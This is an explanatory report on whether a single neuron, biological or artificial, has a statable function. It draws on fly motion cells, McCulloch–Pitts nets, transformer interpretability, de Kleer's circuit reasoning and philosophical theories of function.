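# Can we say what a single neuron computes? Neurons, wires and circuits in brains and artificial networks

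## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through an animal's nervous system. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, are made of much simpler mathematical elements, also called neurons. In this report, *unit* means either kind. Neuroscientists and AI researchers describe units one at a time, calling one an edge detector and another a face cell. They have long disagreed about whether such descriptions are true, or could be, partly because "what does this neuron compute?" can mean three different things.

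One way to say what a neuron computes is to describe its *tuning*, which means the stimuli a unit responds to and how strongly it responds. For example, T4 cells in the fruit fly's visual system respond to moving increases in brightness, and they come in four subtypes, one for each of four cardinal directions (Haag, Mishra and Borst, *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, 2017). A particular T4 cell might respond to a bright edge moving upward and hardly at all to the same edge moving down.

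Another answer gives the cell's *transformation*, the rule that turns a unit's inputs into its output. A single photoreceptor registers brightness but not direction, so the T4 cell has to combine signals from neighbouring points. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded the voltage inside T4 cells and inside the cells that provide their input. Some of those input cells excite T4 when light arrives. Another type, Mi9, inhibits T4 in the dark by releasing glutamate, which opens chloride channels in the T4 membrane and short-circuits any excitation. Mi9 stops releasing glutamate when light reaches its own patch of the visual field. A bright edge moving in T4's preferred direction reaches that patch first, so the inhibition lifts just as the excitation arrives.

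A toy version shows why this resembles multiplication. Put the resting voltage and the chloride voltage at 0 and the excitatory voltage at 1, and let the membrane's leak have conductance 1. The cell's voltage is then

V = g_e / (1 + g_e + g_i)

where g_e and g_i are the excitatory and inhibitory conductances. Start in the dark with g_i = 3 and g_e = 0, so V = 0. Adding excitation of 1 gives 1/5, and lifting the inhibition without any excitation gives 0. Do both and V is 1/2, far more than the two separate effects added together. (Two excitatory inputs of size 1, with no inhibition about, give 1/2 each alone and only 2/3 together.) These numbers are invented, but Groschner and colleagues measured the real counterpart: the cell's electrical resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage peaked, and only for bright edges moving in the preferred direction.

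The remaining answer gives the cell's *role*, which is what it contributes to something the whole system does. Groschner and colleagues suppressed the glutamate receptor in T4 cells and in T5 cells, their counterparts for dark edges. This broadened the T4 cells' tuning. Their response to an edge 60 degrees off the preferred direction was about 90% of the maximum, compared with about 73% in normal T4 cells. Flies with the altered cells, walking on a treadmill, turned too far in response to moving bright edges, though not to dark ones, and had trouble keeping a dark bar in front of them. This suggests that T4 cells help a fly hold its course.

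### Answering one reading without the others

One paper rarely addresses all three readings, and for T4 the answers came at different times. Researchers knew the cell's direction tuning while they were still debating whether it amplifies its response to motion in its preferred direction or suppresses its response to motion in the opposite one. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) found in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* that it does both, in different parts of its receptive field (the region of visual space to which it responds). Even after anatomists had identified the input cells, their transmitters and their positions on the dendrite, the physical basis of the amplification still had to be modelled, as *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* explains.

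A unit's tuning can also be clear when its role is not. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained an artificial network to work out how curved a surface is from the shading in its image. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex cells that most physiologists took for edge or bar detectors, although the network had not been trained to find edges or bars. A physiologist recording from such a unit could have measured its tuning accurately and, quite possibly, still misunderstood its function. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also look at where a unit sends its output, which they named its "projective field". Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, likewise points out that even if an input activates a real neuron, responding to that input may not be the neuron's role in the circuit.

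### Biological and artificial neurons

A typical biological neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. An axon meets another cell at a synapse, where the sending cell releases molecules that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. If enough excitation accumulates, the receiving cell fires a spike, a sharp electrical pulse that runs along its own axon and triggers the release of molecules at its synapses with other cells. Spikes are all-or-nothing, but a neuron can fire them at different rates. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires more the further the animal's body stretches.

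For a cell like this, "computation" has a fairly clear meaning. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, a forum post by an experimental neuroscientist, proposes describing a computation by specifying what counts as input, what counts as output, and how the input becomes the output. In a single neuron, the input is synaptic signals and the output is spikes, so the computation is how the neuron turns those signals into spikes. The neuroscientist doubts that this approach explains much about a whole brain, since a person can sit in the dark and think at length with almost no change in input or output.

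An artificial neuron follows the recipe exactly. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the total through a function f:

output = f(w·x + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is the neuron's *activation*. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, no bias, and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With a bias of −0.7, the sum would be −0.034 and the activation 0, so a negative bias works as a threshold.

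We know this neuron's transformation exactly, but that doesn't tell us its tuning or its role. Suppose the neuron sits deep in a network that classifies photographs. Its inputs x are the activations of earlier neurons, so x = g(s), where s is the photograph and g is everything the earlier layers do. The neuron's tuning is how f(w·g(s) + b) varies across photographs, and we can learn very little about that from the three weights without knowing g. Its role depends on what the later layers do with its activation, which the formula doesn't include. Researchers therefore investigate tuning by experiment, often by searching for the input that makes a neuron fire most strongly. Feucht and Bau describe some neurons in language models that respond to one thing, such as Python code, and *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

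### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

The comparison of neurons with logic devices goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at synapses and that the wiring never changes. On these assumptions, one can treat a neuron's firing as a statement that is true or false, and its wiring as a logical formula relating that statement to others.

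They then gave small nets for a few basic operations: delay, OR, AND, and AND-NOT (fire if A is active and B is not). For AND, let inputs A and B each make one excitatory synapse on a neuron that needs two. It fires only if both are active. Exclusive or, XOR, requires firing when exactly one input is active. With 1 for firing and 0 for silence:

| A | B | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
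| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can produce the XOR column. Such a unit fires when w₁A + w₂B + b > 0. To match XOR, it must stay silent on (0, 0), so b ≤ 0, and fire on each input alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are active, where the XOR output should be 0. Three neurons can compute XOR if one detects "A and not B", another detects "B and not A", and the third computes the OR of their outputs.

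Nets like these make good examples because nothing about them is hidden. In the XOR net, an AND-NOT neuron supplies half of a comparison between two inputs. McCulloch and Pitts use a neuron with the same rule in a net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly leaves a sensation of heat. Both of the neuron's inputs come from the cold receptor, one with an extra delay, so the neuron fires when the cold has just stopped. It then excites the neuron whose firing stands for heat. The two AND-NOT neurons perform the same transformation but have different roles.

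It is unclear how much of this applies to real cells. McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets whose thresholds or connections change with experience are equivalent to nets of unchanging neurons, but they did not regard this formal equivalence as a factual explanation. They also pointed out that indefinitely many differently wired nets satisfy the same formula. In Quanta Magazine, the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls their 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. The XOR proof covers only units that add up all their inputs in one place. Some dendrites can generate their own spikes, and Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, says that single human neurons with such dendrites can compute XOR.

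### Transformers

Much recent work on artificial units concerns language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The artificial neurons are in the MLP.

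Neither part replaces what it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), each reads from a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and adds its result back in. At one token position, with r₀ for the embedding and aᵢ and mᵢ for what attention and the MLP contribute at layer i,

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

The stream is thus a running sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far, and the model computes its final prediction from the total. An MLP neuron takes its inputs from the whole stream, computes an activation, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, scaled by that activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. In many current models, including Meta's Llama 3, a neuron computes two weighted sums instead of the single one in f(w·x + b), passes one through a smooth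 function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other.

The individual numbers in the residual stream are not special, because one could rotate the space they span, adjust every weight that reads from it or adds to it, and get a model that behaves identically. MLP neurons are different. The network applies f to each of them separately, so rotating their space would generally change the model's behavior. Researchers call these neurons a *privileged basis*. This gives some reason to expect an individual neuron to mean more than an arbitrary mixture of neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

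Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied that expectation to Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". They then scored each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest scorers and fixed all the other MLP neurons at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference. When they used the numbers that the MLP adds to the stream instead of the neurons' own activations, they needed a set roughly a hundred times larger. The scoring doesn't require knowing what any of these neurons responds to in ordinary text, so the method identified a role without establishing the neurons' tuning. However, this is the role of a group on simple template sentences, and what each neuron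 contributes is a separate question.

### The main positions

People who disagree about single units are often answering different readings, so some of the positions below are compatible.

- Single units have functions that one can state. Horace Barlow extended the "neuron doctrine" to perception on this view, and *Zoom In*, an essay of 2020 on image-recognising networks, reports that individual artificial neurons seem understandable, even some that looked inscrutable at first.
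- Units have functions only within a circuit, a position close to that of Lehky and Sejnowski, and one that gets some support from Halassa's observation that a circuit's architecture can specify its computation.
- The proper object is a population of units, as Yuste argues for brains, or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted mixture of activations), which the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers on reverse-engineering networks, lists beside the single neuron as the counterpart of a variable in a computer program; much of the motivation on the artificial side is *superposition*, the packing of more features into a network than it has units.
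- No short answer need exist: a complete mechanistic description may be too complex for anyone to understand, as *Model reduction as interpretability* warns, and Dechter (2012), in *Should neurons be interpretable?*, compares the hope of reading neurons with trying to learn how a computer works by watching its bits flip, though he suspects that the comparison may be wrong.

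## Conceptual arguments: what gives a part of a circuit its function

The problem is easier in electronics, because people design circuits and can usually say what each part is for. Almost all there is to say about an ideal wire is that its voltage is the same along its length. The current through a resistor is the voltage across it divided by its resistance (Ohm's law, I = V/R). In a transistor, a small voltage or current at one of the three terminals controls a larger current between the other two. A logic gate is a handful of transistors whose output voltage is high or low depending on which inputs are high, so an engineer can describe it with a truth table and ignore the currents.

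Each of these descriptions gives a transformation, but how a logic gate transforms high and low voltages doesn't determine what it computes. One common gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If the designer lets high stand for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes OR.

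### One resistor in three circuits

A 10 kΩ resistor connects a 5 V supply to an input pin of a chip, and a switch connects that pin to ground. While the switch is open, almost no current flows, so the pin stays at 5 V. When the switch closes, the pin drops to 0 V, leaving 5 V across the resistor and a current of 5 V / 10,000 Ω = 0.5 mA. Engineers call this a pull-up resistor. It holds the pin high when nothing else is pulling it low, and it keeps the closed switch from short-circuiting the supply.

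Now put the resistor in series with another 10 kΩ resistor across the same supply. Each of them drops half the voltage, so the point between them sits at 2.5 V, which some other part of the device can use as a reference. Or feed a varying signal through the resistor into a 100 nF capacitor whose far side is grounded, and take the output from the point where they meet. This makes a low-pass filter with cut-off frequency

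f = 1/(2πRC) = 1/(2π × 10⁴ × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 159 Hz

Signals well below 159 Hz come through nearly unchanged, while one at 1,590 Hz comes out at about a tenth of its original size.

The resistor has one transformation and three roles. Someone who removed it and measured it on a bench would get 10 kΩ each time and could not tell which circuit it came from. The roles also differ in how much they depend on the exact transformation. A 4.7 kΩ resistor would work well as a pull-up, but in the filter it would raise the cut-off to about 339 Hz.

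An artificial neuron can have more than one role in the same way. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs that are always 0 or 1, and let

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND on binary inputs x₁ and x₂. Its output is h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The same neuron can be used in a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and produces a sum digit and a carry digit. (In binary, 1 + 1 = 10, so the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1.) The carry is h, and the sum digit is the XOR of the inputs, which equals x₁ + x₂ − 2h.

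| x₁ | x₂ | carry: h | sum: x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So the neuron supplies the carry and also corrects the sum, by cancelling the unwanted 2 in the bottom row. Its transformation and tuning are the same in both roles. Only its outgoing weights differ, with 1 towards the carry and −2 towards the sum.

Calling h an AND neuron also depends on its inputs. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, then h = 2, even though one input is absent. The formula holds for any inputs, but "AND" describes h correctly only because the rest of the network sends it nothing but zeros and ones.

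### No function in structure

AI researchers ran into a similar problem around 1980 while writing programs to work out how a device behaves from a list of its parts. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown at Xerox PARC wrote one such program, ENVISION. It received a description of a device's components and connections, looked up each type of component in a library of general models, and worked out how a disturbance would spread through the device. De Kleer and Brown (1982) saw that a program like this could succeed just because whoever wrote the library had already put the answers in it. They therefore adopted a rule called "no function in structure", under which the law for a part may not presume that the whole device works.

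*A Framework For A Qualitative Physics* (Brown and de Kleer, 1984) illustrates the rule with a light switch. A proper law for the library would be that a closed switch lets current through if there is a voltage to drive it. A law that current flows when the switch is on and stops when it is off is true of the switches in most offices but false in general. If two switches are in series, one closed and one open, no current flows through the closed one. The faulty law assumes a working lighting circuit around the switch. Under a companion principle, locality, the law for one part also can't mention any other particular part.

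By this standard, f(w·x + b) is a good law for an artificial neuron, and "Python-code neuron" is a bad one because it assumes that the earlier layers are processing the usual kind of text in the usual way. The label may still be true, just as the office description is true of offices, but it describes the neuron in its setting and may not hold in a different one.

Brown and de Kleer admit that nobody can follow the rule strictly, because every way of dividing a device into parts already assumes something about what matters. They settle for assumptions that hold across a whole class of devices. Ordinary circuit theory, for instance, assumes that the circuit is small compared with the wavelengths of its signals. Even this assumption sometimes fails, as when two wires run so close together that an engineer must model them as a transmission line. One such assumption in neuroscience is that a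 neuron adds up all its inputs in a single place, but it fails for cells whose dendrites generate spikes.

Knowing a component's law may not even settle which of its terminals are inputs. De Kleer and Brown describe a valve by

dP + dA − dQ = 0

where dP, dA and dQ are the directions of change in the pressure across the valve, its open area and the flow through it. If the area grows while the flow stays constant, the pressure must fall. If the pressure rises while the area stays constant, the flow must rise. Which change is the cause depends on the rest of the device. A resistor is like this too, since a fixed voltage can set its current or a fixed current its voltage. Artificial neurons are not, and biological ones mostly are not, because signals normally pass through them in one direction. A neuron's transformation therefore tells us more about its place in the system than a resistor's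 does, though still not its role.

### How de Kleer assigned purposes

If the law of a part leaves out its purpose, the purpose must come from somewhere else. In De Kleer's *A Theory of Plans for Electronic Circuits* (1977), it comes from the explanation of the module that contains the part. A "plan" for a circuit divides the circuit into modules, describes each module's input-output behaviour, and explains how the smaller modules inside it produce that behaviour. The same resistor can therefore be a load in one module and a crude current source in another. Everett (1995) gives a mechanical example. A working turbine expands and cools the fluid passing through it and turns a shaft, but its function may be either to produce work or to cool the fluid.

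Each module gets its purpose from the larger module that contains it, up to the whole device, where someone has to choose a point of view. De Kleer notes that a radio can also be a weapon or an heirloom. The choice is usually easy for a radio, but it is less obvious which description of a whole brain to use.

De Kleer found that a strict hierarchy was too simple even for ordinary circuits. One power supply serves many modules. Two amplifier stages can share a capacitor, which acts as the output capacitor of one and the input capacitor of the other. The half-adder's AND neuron is also shared, so a description that gave it only one parent would miss half of what it contributes.

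He also gives an example in which knowing everything about the behaviour of the whole doesn't reveal what each part does. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Trying all four combinations of inputs is enough to prove that a circuit is a two-input NAND gate. But in de Kleer's simplified circuit, one transistor computes the NAND and another only amplifies the result, and the four tests do not reveal this. If complete knowledge of behaviour doesn't settle the roles of two transistors, a good description of what an animal or a language model does is unlikely to settle the roles of its neurons.

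It is hard to recover roles from a wiring diagram because there are so many possibilities. If each of 20 components could play any of three roles, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. De Kleer's thesis, *Causal and Teleological Reasoning in Circuit Recognition* (1979), described a program that first worked out the possible mechanisms from cause and effect. Where several remained, it required every component to have an appropriate purpose, which removed all the ambiguities. De Kleer called the result a rationalization, with no guarantee that the circuit really worked that way. Davies (1999), summarising de Kleer's later paper *How Circuits Work*, points out that such criteria assume good design and might fail if someone had added a component to make the circuit look like a house. Nobody has the same grounds for assuming that every neuron in a brain or a trained network has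 a purpose.

### Present contribution or past selection

Much of the philosophical debate about what functions are goes back to *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). Cummins thought that a part's function helps explain what the system containing it can do. Earlier theories tried to use the function to explain why the part is there, which he thought was a mistake except for things made deliberately. On his account, a part's function in a system is relative to an analysis of how the system manages to do something, G. The part has the function of doing F if it can do F in that system and the analysis correctly explains the system's ability to do G partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

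Cummins includes circuit diagrams among his examples. Each symbol stands for anything with a certain capacity, and the lines show how these capacities combine. In the pull-up circuit, G is the capacity to signal whether the switch is open or closed, and F is the resistor's capacity to hold the pin at 5 V when the switch is open. The resistor also gives off 2.5 milliwatts of heat while the switch is closed, but the heat isn't part of any explanation of the signal, so heating isn't the resistor's function there. Cummins says much the same about the heart, which makes a noise as well as pumping blood.

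A part can have a function without being necessary. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, even if the right kidney could manage alone. Cummins used this example, along with the duplication of mechanisms across the two halves of the brain, against theories that defined functions as necessary conditions. Likewise, if an animal behaves normally after experimenters silence a neuron, the neuron may still have contributed to that behavior before.

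An obvious objection to Cummins's account is that it lets too many things count as functions. One could analyse the noise of the circulatory system and conclude that the heart's function is to supply the throbbing. Cummins replies that such an analysis is of little interest, because the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole. An analysis is more valuable when the parts are much simpler than the whole, when they do something different in kind, and when their organisation has to account for a large difference between them and the whole. He accepts that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree. A correct explanation of a language model's choice of verb in terms of weighted sums should do well on all three counts.

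*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* calls this the systemic approach and contrasts it with an etiological one, which explains a part's function by its history. On the best-known etiological account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts have the function of pumping because animals whose hearts pumped left more descendants, but they don't have the function of making a thumping sound, which gave no such advantage.

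Cummins denied that what a structure does could explain its presence in this way. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a compartment that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is too little water. He argued that both have the vacuole because their genetic plans specify it. Natural selection, he wrote, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set." This seems to overlook that trimming the set determines which plans remain for later mutations to build on. Past effects can therefore help to explain why later organisms have a structure. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* defends the general position, against Cummins, that functions can be part of the causal explanation of evolved structures.

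The more important disagreement for neuroscience is over whether a damaged part keeps its function. On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to perform a function in order to have it. A heart that can no longer pump therefore no longer has the function of pumping, and it becomes hard to say that anything has gone wrong with it. On a selection theory, the heart still has that function, because damage doesn't change its history. Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate rely on a minimal notion of function and on a notion of "normal-proper" function, and that Cummins's original notion is neither of these. She also holds that normal-proper functions can be useful in such explanations even if past selection determines them.

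Both theories apply to the fly's T4 cells. On Cummins's account, signalling the direction of a moving bright edge is a function of T4 relative to an explanation of how the fly holds its course. The experiments on flies with suppressed glutamate receptors provide evidence for this kind of claim. A selection theorist would ask what T4 cells did for the ancestors of today's flies. The answer may well be the same, but we can't check it by recording from those ancestors.

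Selection is harder to apply to a neuron whose tuning comes from experience. Evolution can't have favoured a particular cell for responding to the face of a particular acquaintance, though it may have favoured a brain area that learns to recognise faces. The selection theorist would have to count learning within a single life as a further kind of selection.

Lehky and Sejnowski's network learned to judge curvature from shading and developed units with edge-like tuning. The theories agree that detecting edges is not the function of these units, because training did not reward it and the output did not need it. The theories disagree when someone reuses a network. If engineers train a network to classify photographs of animals, then keep its units unchanged and train a new output layer to find tumours in scans, a unit that once helped to tell leopards from cats may now help to find tumours.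 On Cummins's account, this is its function in the new system. On a history-based theory, its function would still be to help tell leopards from cats. Cummins has a similar example in which a stone fragment from a collapsed building lands upright on a mosaic, and the local people use it as a sundial for centuries. He allows that this use may give the stone a function, although its shadow has nothing to do with why it is there.

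When researchers ask about a unit's role, they are usually asking Cummins's question, which can only be answered relative to a particular capacity of a particular system. "What does this neuron do?" may have several correct answers because people have different capacities or systems in mind. The selection view adds a standard of correct performance, which Cummins's account lacks.

### Whether neurons are the right parts

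All this assumes that the neuron is the right part to ask about, which Cao (2014) questions in *Signaling in the Brain*. If the brain's function is to process signals that carry information, then its functional units are whatever sends and receives those signals. Neurons are the usual candidates, with spikes as the signals. Cao points out that synapses fit this description better, and that activity in glia, which are non-neuronal cells, might also count as signalling. Synapses are attractive candidates because a neuron with thousands of synapses sends the same spike towards all of them, but what arrives on the other side can differ from one synapse to the next.

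Cummins had already used glia as an example in a footnote. He wrote that they are plainly part of the brain, but whether they belong to the nervous system or merely assist it depends on whether their capacities help explain how an animal responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. That makes the question partly empirical, and the evidence has shifted more than once. Nautilus reports that in 1997 Andrea Volterra and colleagues saw rat astrocytes, a type of glial cell, respond to neurons with waves of calcium. Between 2000 and 2012, more than 100 papers presented evidence that astrocytes communicate at synapses. In 2014 researchers found that a key mouse model was flawed, which cast doubt on earlier studies, but Volterra has since produced new evidence that some astrocytes actively take part in the brain's electrical signalling. Even if he is right, neurons would keep their functions,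 though they would not be the only functional units.

### Wires, gates, variables and buses

With artificial networks we can at least list all the parts. Which parts of a circuit or a program do they resemble?

An artificial neuron is a poor match for a wire, since a wire passes on a signal unchanged and a neuron computes a new one from many inputs. There is an exception. A ReLU neuron with a single weight of 1, no bias and an input that is never negative outputs exactly what it receives, so it *is* a wire for those inputs. In the usual case, though, the wire corresponds better to the path by which a neuron's activation reaches later neurons. (Engineers often send several signals along one wire, which complicates even this.)

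A logic gate is a closer match, as the AND neuron shows, but a digital gate turns slightly wrong voltages back into clean highs and lows, and most artificial neurons don't. Given inputs of 0.9 and 0.9, the AND neuron outputs 0.8, which is further from 1 than either input. An analogue circuit that adds up several voltages and then blocks negative totals is a better match for f(w·x + b) with ReLU.

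In that circuit the weights would be resistors. If two 1 V inputs connect through resistors of 10 kΩ and 20 kΩ to a point that an amplifier holds at 0 V, their currents are 0.1 mA and 0.05 mA, so the first input counts twice as much in the total. A weight is therefore a connection with a component in it. A weight of 0 is a missing connection, and a weight of 1 is an ideal wire. Any other weight changes the signal, and a negative one needs an extra stage to invert the signal.

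*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation space, then corresponds to a variable. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has no variable names to go by, and must work out which parts of memory belong together and what each one represents.

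Olah wants this because nobody can understand a large network by listing its outputs for every input. Even 100 binary inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly 10³⁰. A network's parameters, like a program's code, describe the same behaviour far more briefly, if we can read them. But a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little until we know what x and y represent, and we learn that partly from how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, a weight between two neurons means little until we know what the neurons represent, which we learn partly from their other weights. Olah says that finding interpretable variables is arguably the central task. He argues that a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far harder.

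Strictly, a neuron corresponds to a whole line of code, such as "h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)", rather than just the variable h. The right-hand side gives the neuron's transformation. The neuron's tuning is how the value of h changes as the program runs on different inputs, and its role depends on the later lines that read h. The program analogy therefore covers all three readings, which is a good reason to prefer it to the wire or the gate. However, it doesn't guarantee that individual neurons are the variables. Olah compares the privileged basis to the way computers handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together, but polysemantic neurons break this pattern by responding to unrelated features.

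De Kleer noted in 1977 that methods for understanding programs do not transfer directly to circuits. A program runs its steps in a strict order, while the parts of a circuit all operate continuously and at once. In this respect, a brain is more like a circuit and a transformer is more like a program, since each layer of a transformer must finish before the next one starts.

The residual stream resembles a bus, the set of lines through which the parts of a computer exchange data, because all the layers share it. But devices on an ordinary bus take turns, and each new message replaces the last, whereas the stream is a running sum. If one layer adds 3 to a number in the stream, a later layer can cancel that only by adding −3. The stream's individual numbers also have no fixed jobs, unlike the lines of a bus.

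### Learned and designed systems

The manufacturer of a standard 10 kΩ resistor doesn't know what circuit it will end up in, and the resistor obeys the same law in all of them. That is why the no-function-in-structure rule suits electronics. A trained neuron also has a law of its own, but training adjusted its weights together with those of the neurons around it. If someone copied the neuron into another network, its weights would multiply different quantities, and the result would probably be useless.

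Designed devices also have levels. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster discusses an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor. He describes how one might work up through a chip, testing single transistors first, then gates, then small circuits such as adders. The neuron is arguably the brain's nearest equivalent to a transistor, and its biophysics is reasonably well understood. But nobody knows what the brain's next level up consists of, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules at all. De Kleer's method derives the purposes of parts from the modules that contain them, so it can't be used without some idea of what those modules are.

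Learned systems may also break the rules of good design that made de Kleer's method work. One of the rules in Davies's summary is that two voltages won't exactly cancel, since that would waste work. But in a residual stream, cancellation is the only way to remove what an earlier layer wrote. A trained network can also contain ReLU neurons that never activate on ordinary input, so a researcher who looked for a purpose in every neuron would end up inventing purposes for some of them.

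In one respect, history is more informative about artificial networks than about organisms. Cummins objected that natural selection can't alter a genetic plan, but training does alter a network's weights according to their effects. At each step the training program estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. A selection theorist can therefore appeal to a documented process. But the process shows only that changes to the weights reduced the error, which is far from enough to establish a claim such as "this neuron is for closing brackets".

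### Dechter's argument about learning

The difference between designing and learning also underlies an argument for interpretable neurons, which Dechter poses as a question. We don't expect to understand a computer by watching its bits flip, and Dechter suggests this is because of how we change computers. We write whole programs, which alter many behaviours at once, so nothing smaller than a program needs a meaning of its own. Perhaps brains instead change in small, local steps, at the scale of individual neurons. If those steps can make coherent differences to what an animal knows or does, then individual neurons must carry coherent meaning.

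The comparison with bits may understate how much we can learn from a single part of a computer. Olah compares a neuron to a variable, and programmers learn a great deal by watching a variable change.

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because we know exactly how training changes them. For a neuron with activation h = f(z), where z = w·x + b, one step of basic gradient training changes the weight on input xᵢ by

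Δwᵢ = −η × (∂L/∂h) × f′(z) × xᵢ

Here L is the network's error on an example, η sets the size of the step, and f′(z) is the slope of f at z. The last two factors depend only on the neuron and its input, but ∂L/∂h is the effect of the neuron's activation on the error, and depends on everything between the neuron and the output. Training also updates all the weights in the same step, usually after averaging over many examples.

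In a small example, two ReLU neurons each receive the input 1 through a weight of 0.2, and the network's output is the sum of their activations, 0.4. The correct output is 1. If L is half the squared error and h is a neuron's activation, ∂L/∂h is −0.6 for both neurons, so a gradient step with learning rate η = 0.5 raises each weight by 0.3. Both weights are now 0.5, and the output is correct. The network has learned one thing, split equally between the two neurons. If training had changed one neuron at a time, as Dechter supposes, it could have raised one weight to 0.8 and left the other at 0.2.

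It also isn't clear that one-at-a-time changes would establish the conclusion. Suppose the half-adder's AND neuron starts with an outgoing weight of 0 to the sum, so that the output there is x₁ + x₂. Changing that one weight to −2 turns the output into XOR. This local change has a coherent effect, but the neuron computes AND both before and after it. Only the neuron's role changes, through one of its connections. Still, the change works only because a neuron already stood for "both inputs are on". This supports a weaker version of Dechter's idea, namely that small changes are more likely to have sensible effects in a system whose units already mean something.

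Gradient training does support Dechter's argument in another way. When a ReLU neuron is inactive, f′(z) is 0, so the current example doesn't change its incoming weights. It doesn't change the outgoing weights either, because their updates are proportional to the neuron's activation. Each neuron therefore learns only from examples that activate it. If only a few neurons in a layer were active for any given input, training on Python code would mainly change the neurons that respond to Python code, and Dechter's picture would be roughly right. If hundreds were active, the change would be spread across all of them, and each neuron's share might mean nothing on its own.

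## Mathematical arguments: when several computations share the same units

Whether one neuron's share means anything depends partly on whether neurons are the right way to divide up a layer. Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but doing the same to its MLP neurons generally changes it. An example with two units shows why.

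### Rotating two units

Suppose a layer has two units and no activation function, so each unit just outputs its weighted sum, h₁ or h₂. A unit in the next layer reads them with weights 2 and 1, and so receives 2h₁ + h₂. Now turn the axes through 45 degrees, which replaces the two units with

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

and change the reading weights to 3/√2 and −1/√2. If h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the original total is 7. The new units output 4/√2 and −2/√2, and the new total is 12/2 + 2/2, which is also 7. The totals agree for every other pair of values too.

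The new units are weighted sums of the same inputs, so we could have built the layer with them from the start. If h₁ responded to cats and h₂ to dogs, u₁ would respond equally to both, while u₂ would go up for dogs and down for cats. The two networks give the same answer to every photograph, so we can't tell from their behaviour which pair of tunings is the better description. In matrix form, if W holds the weights into the layer and V the weights out of it, then (VM⁻¹)(MW) = VW for any invertible matrix M. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for word embeddings.

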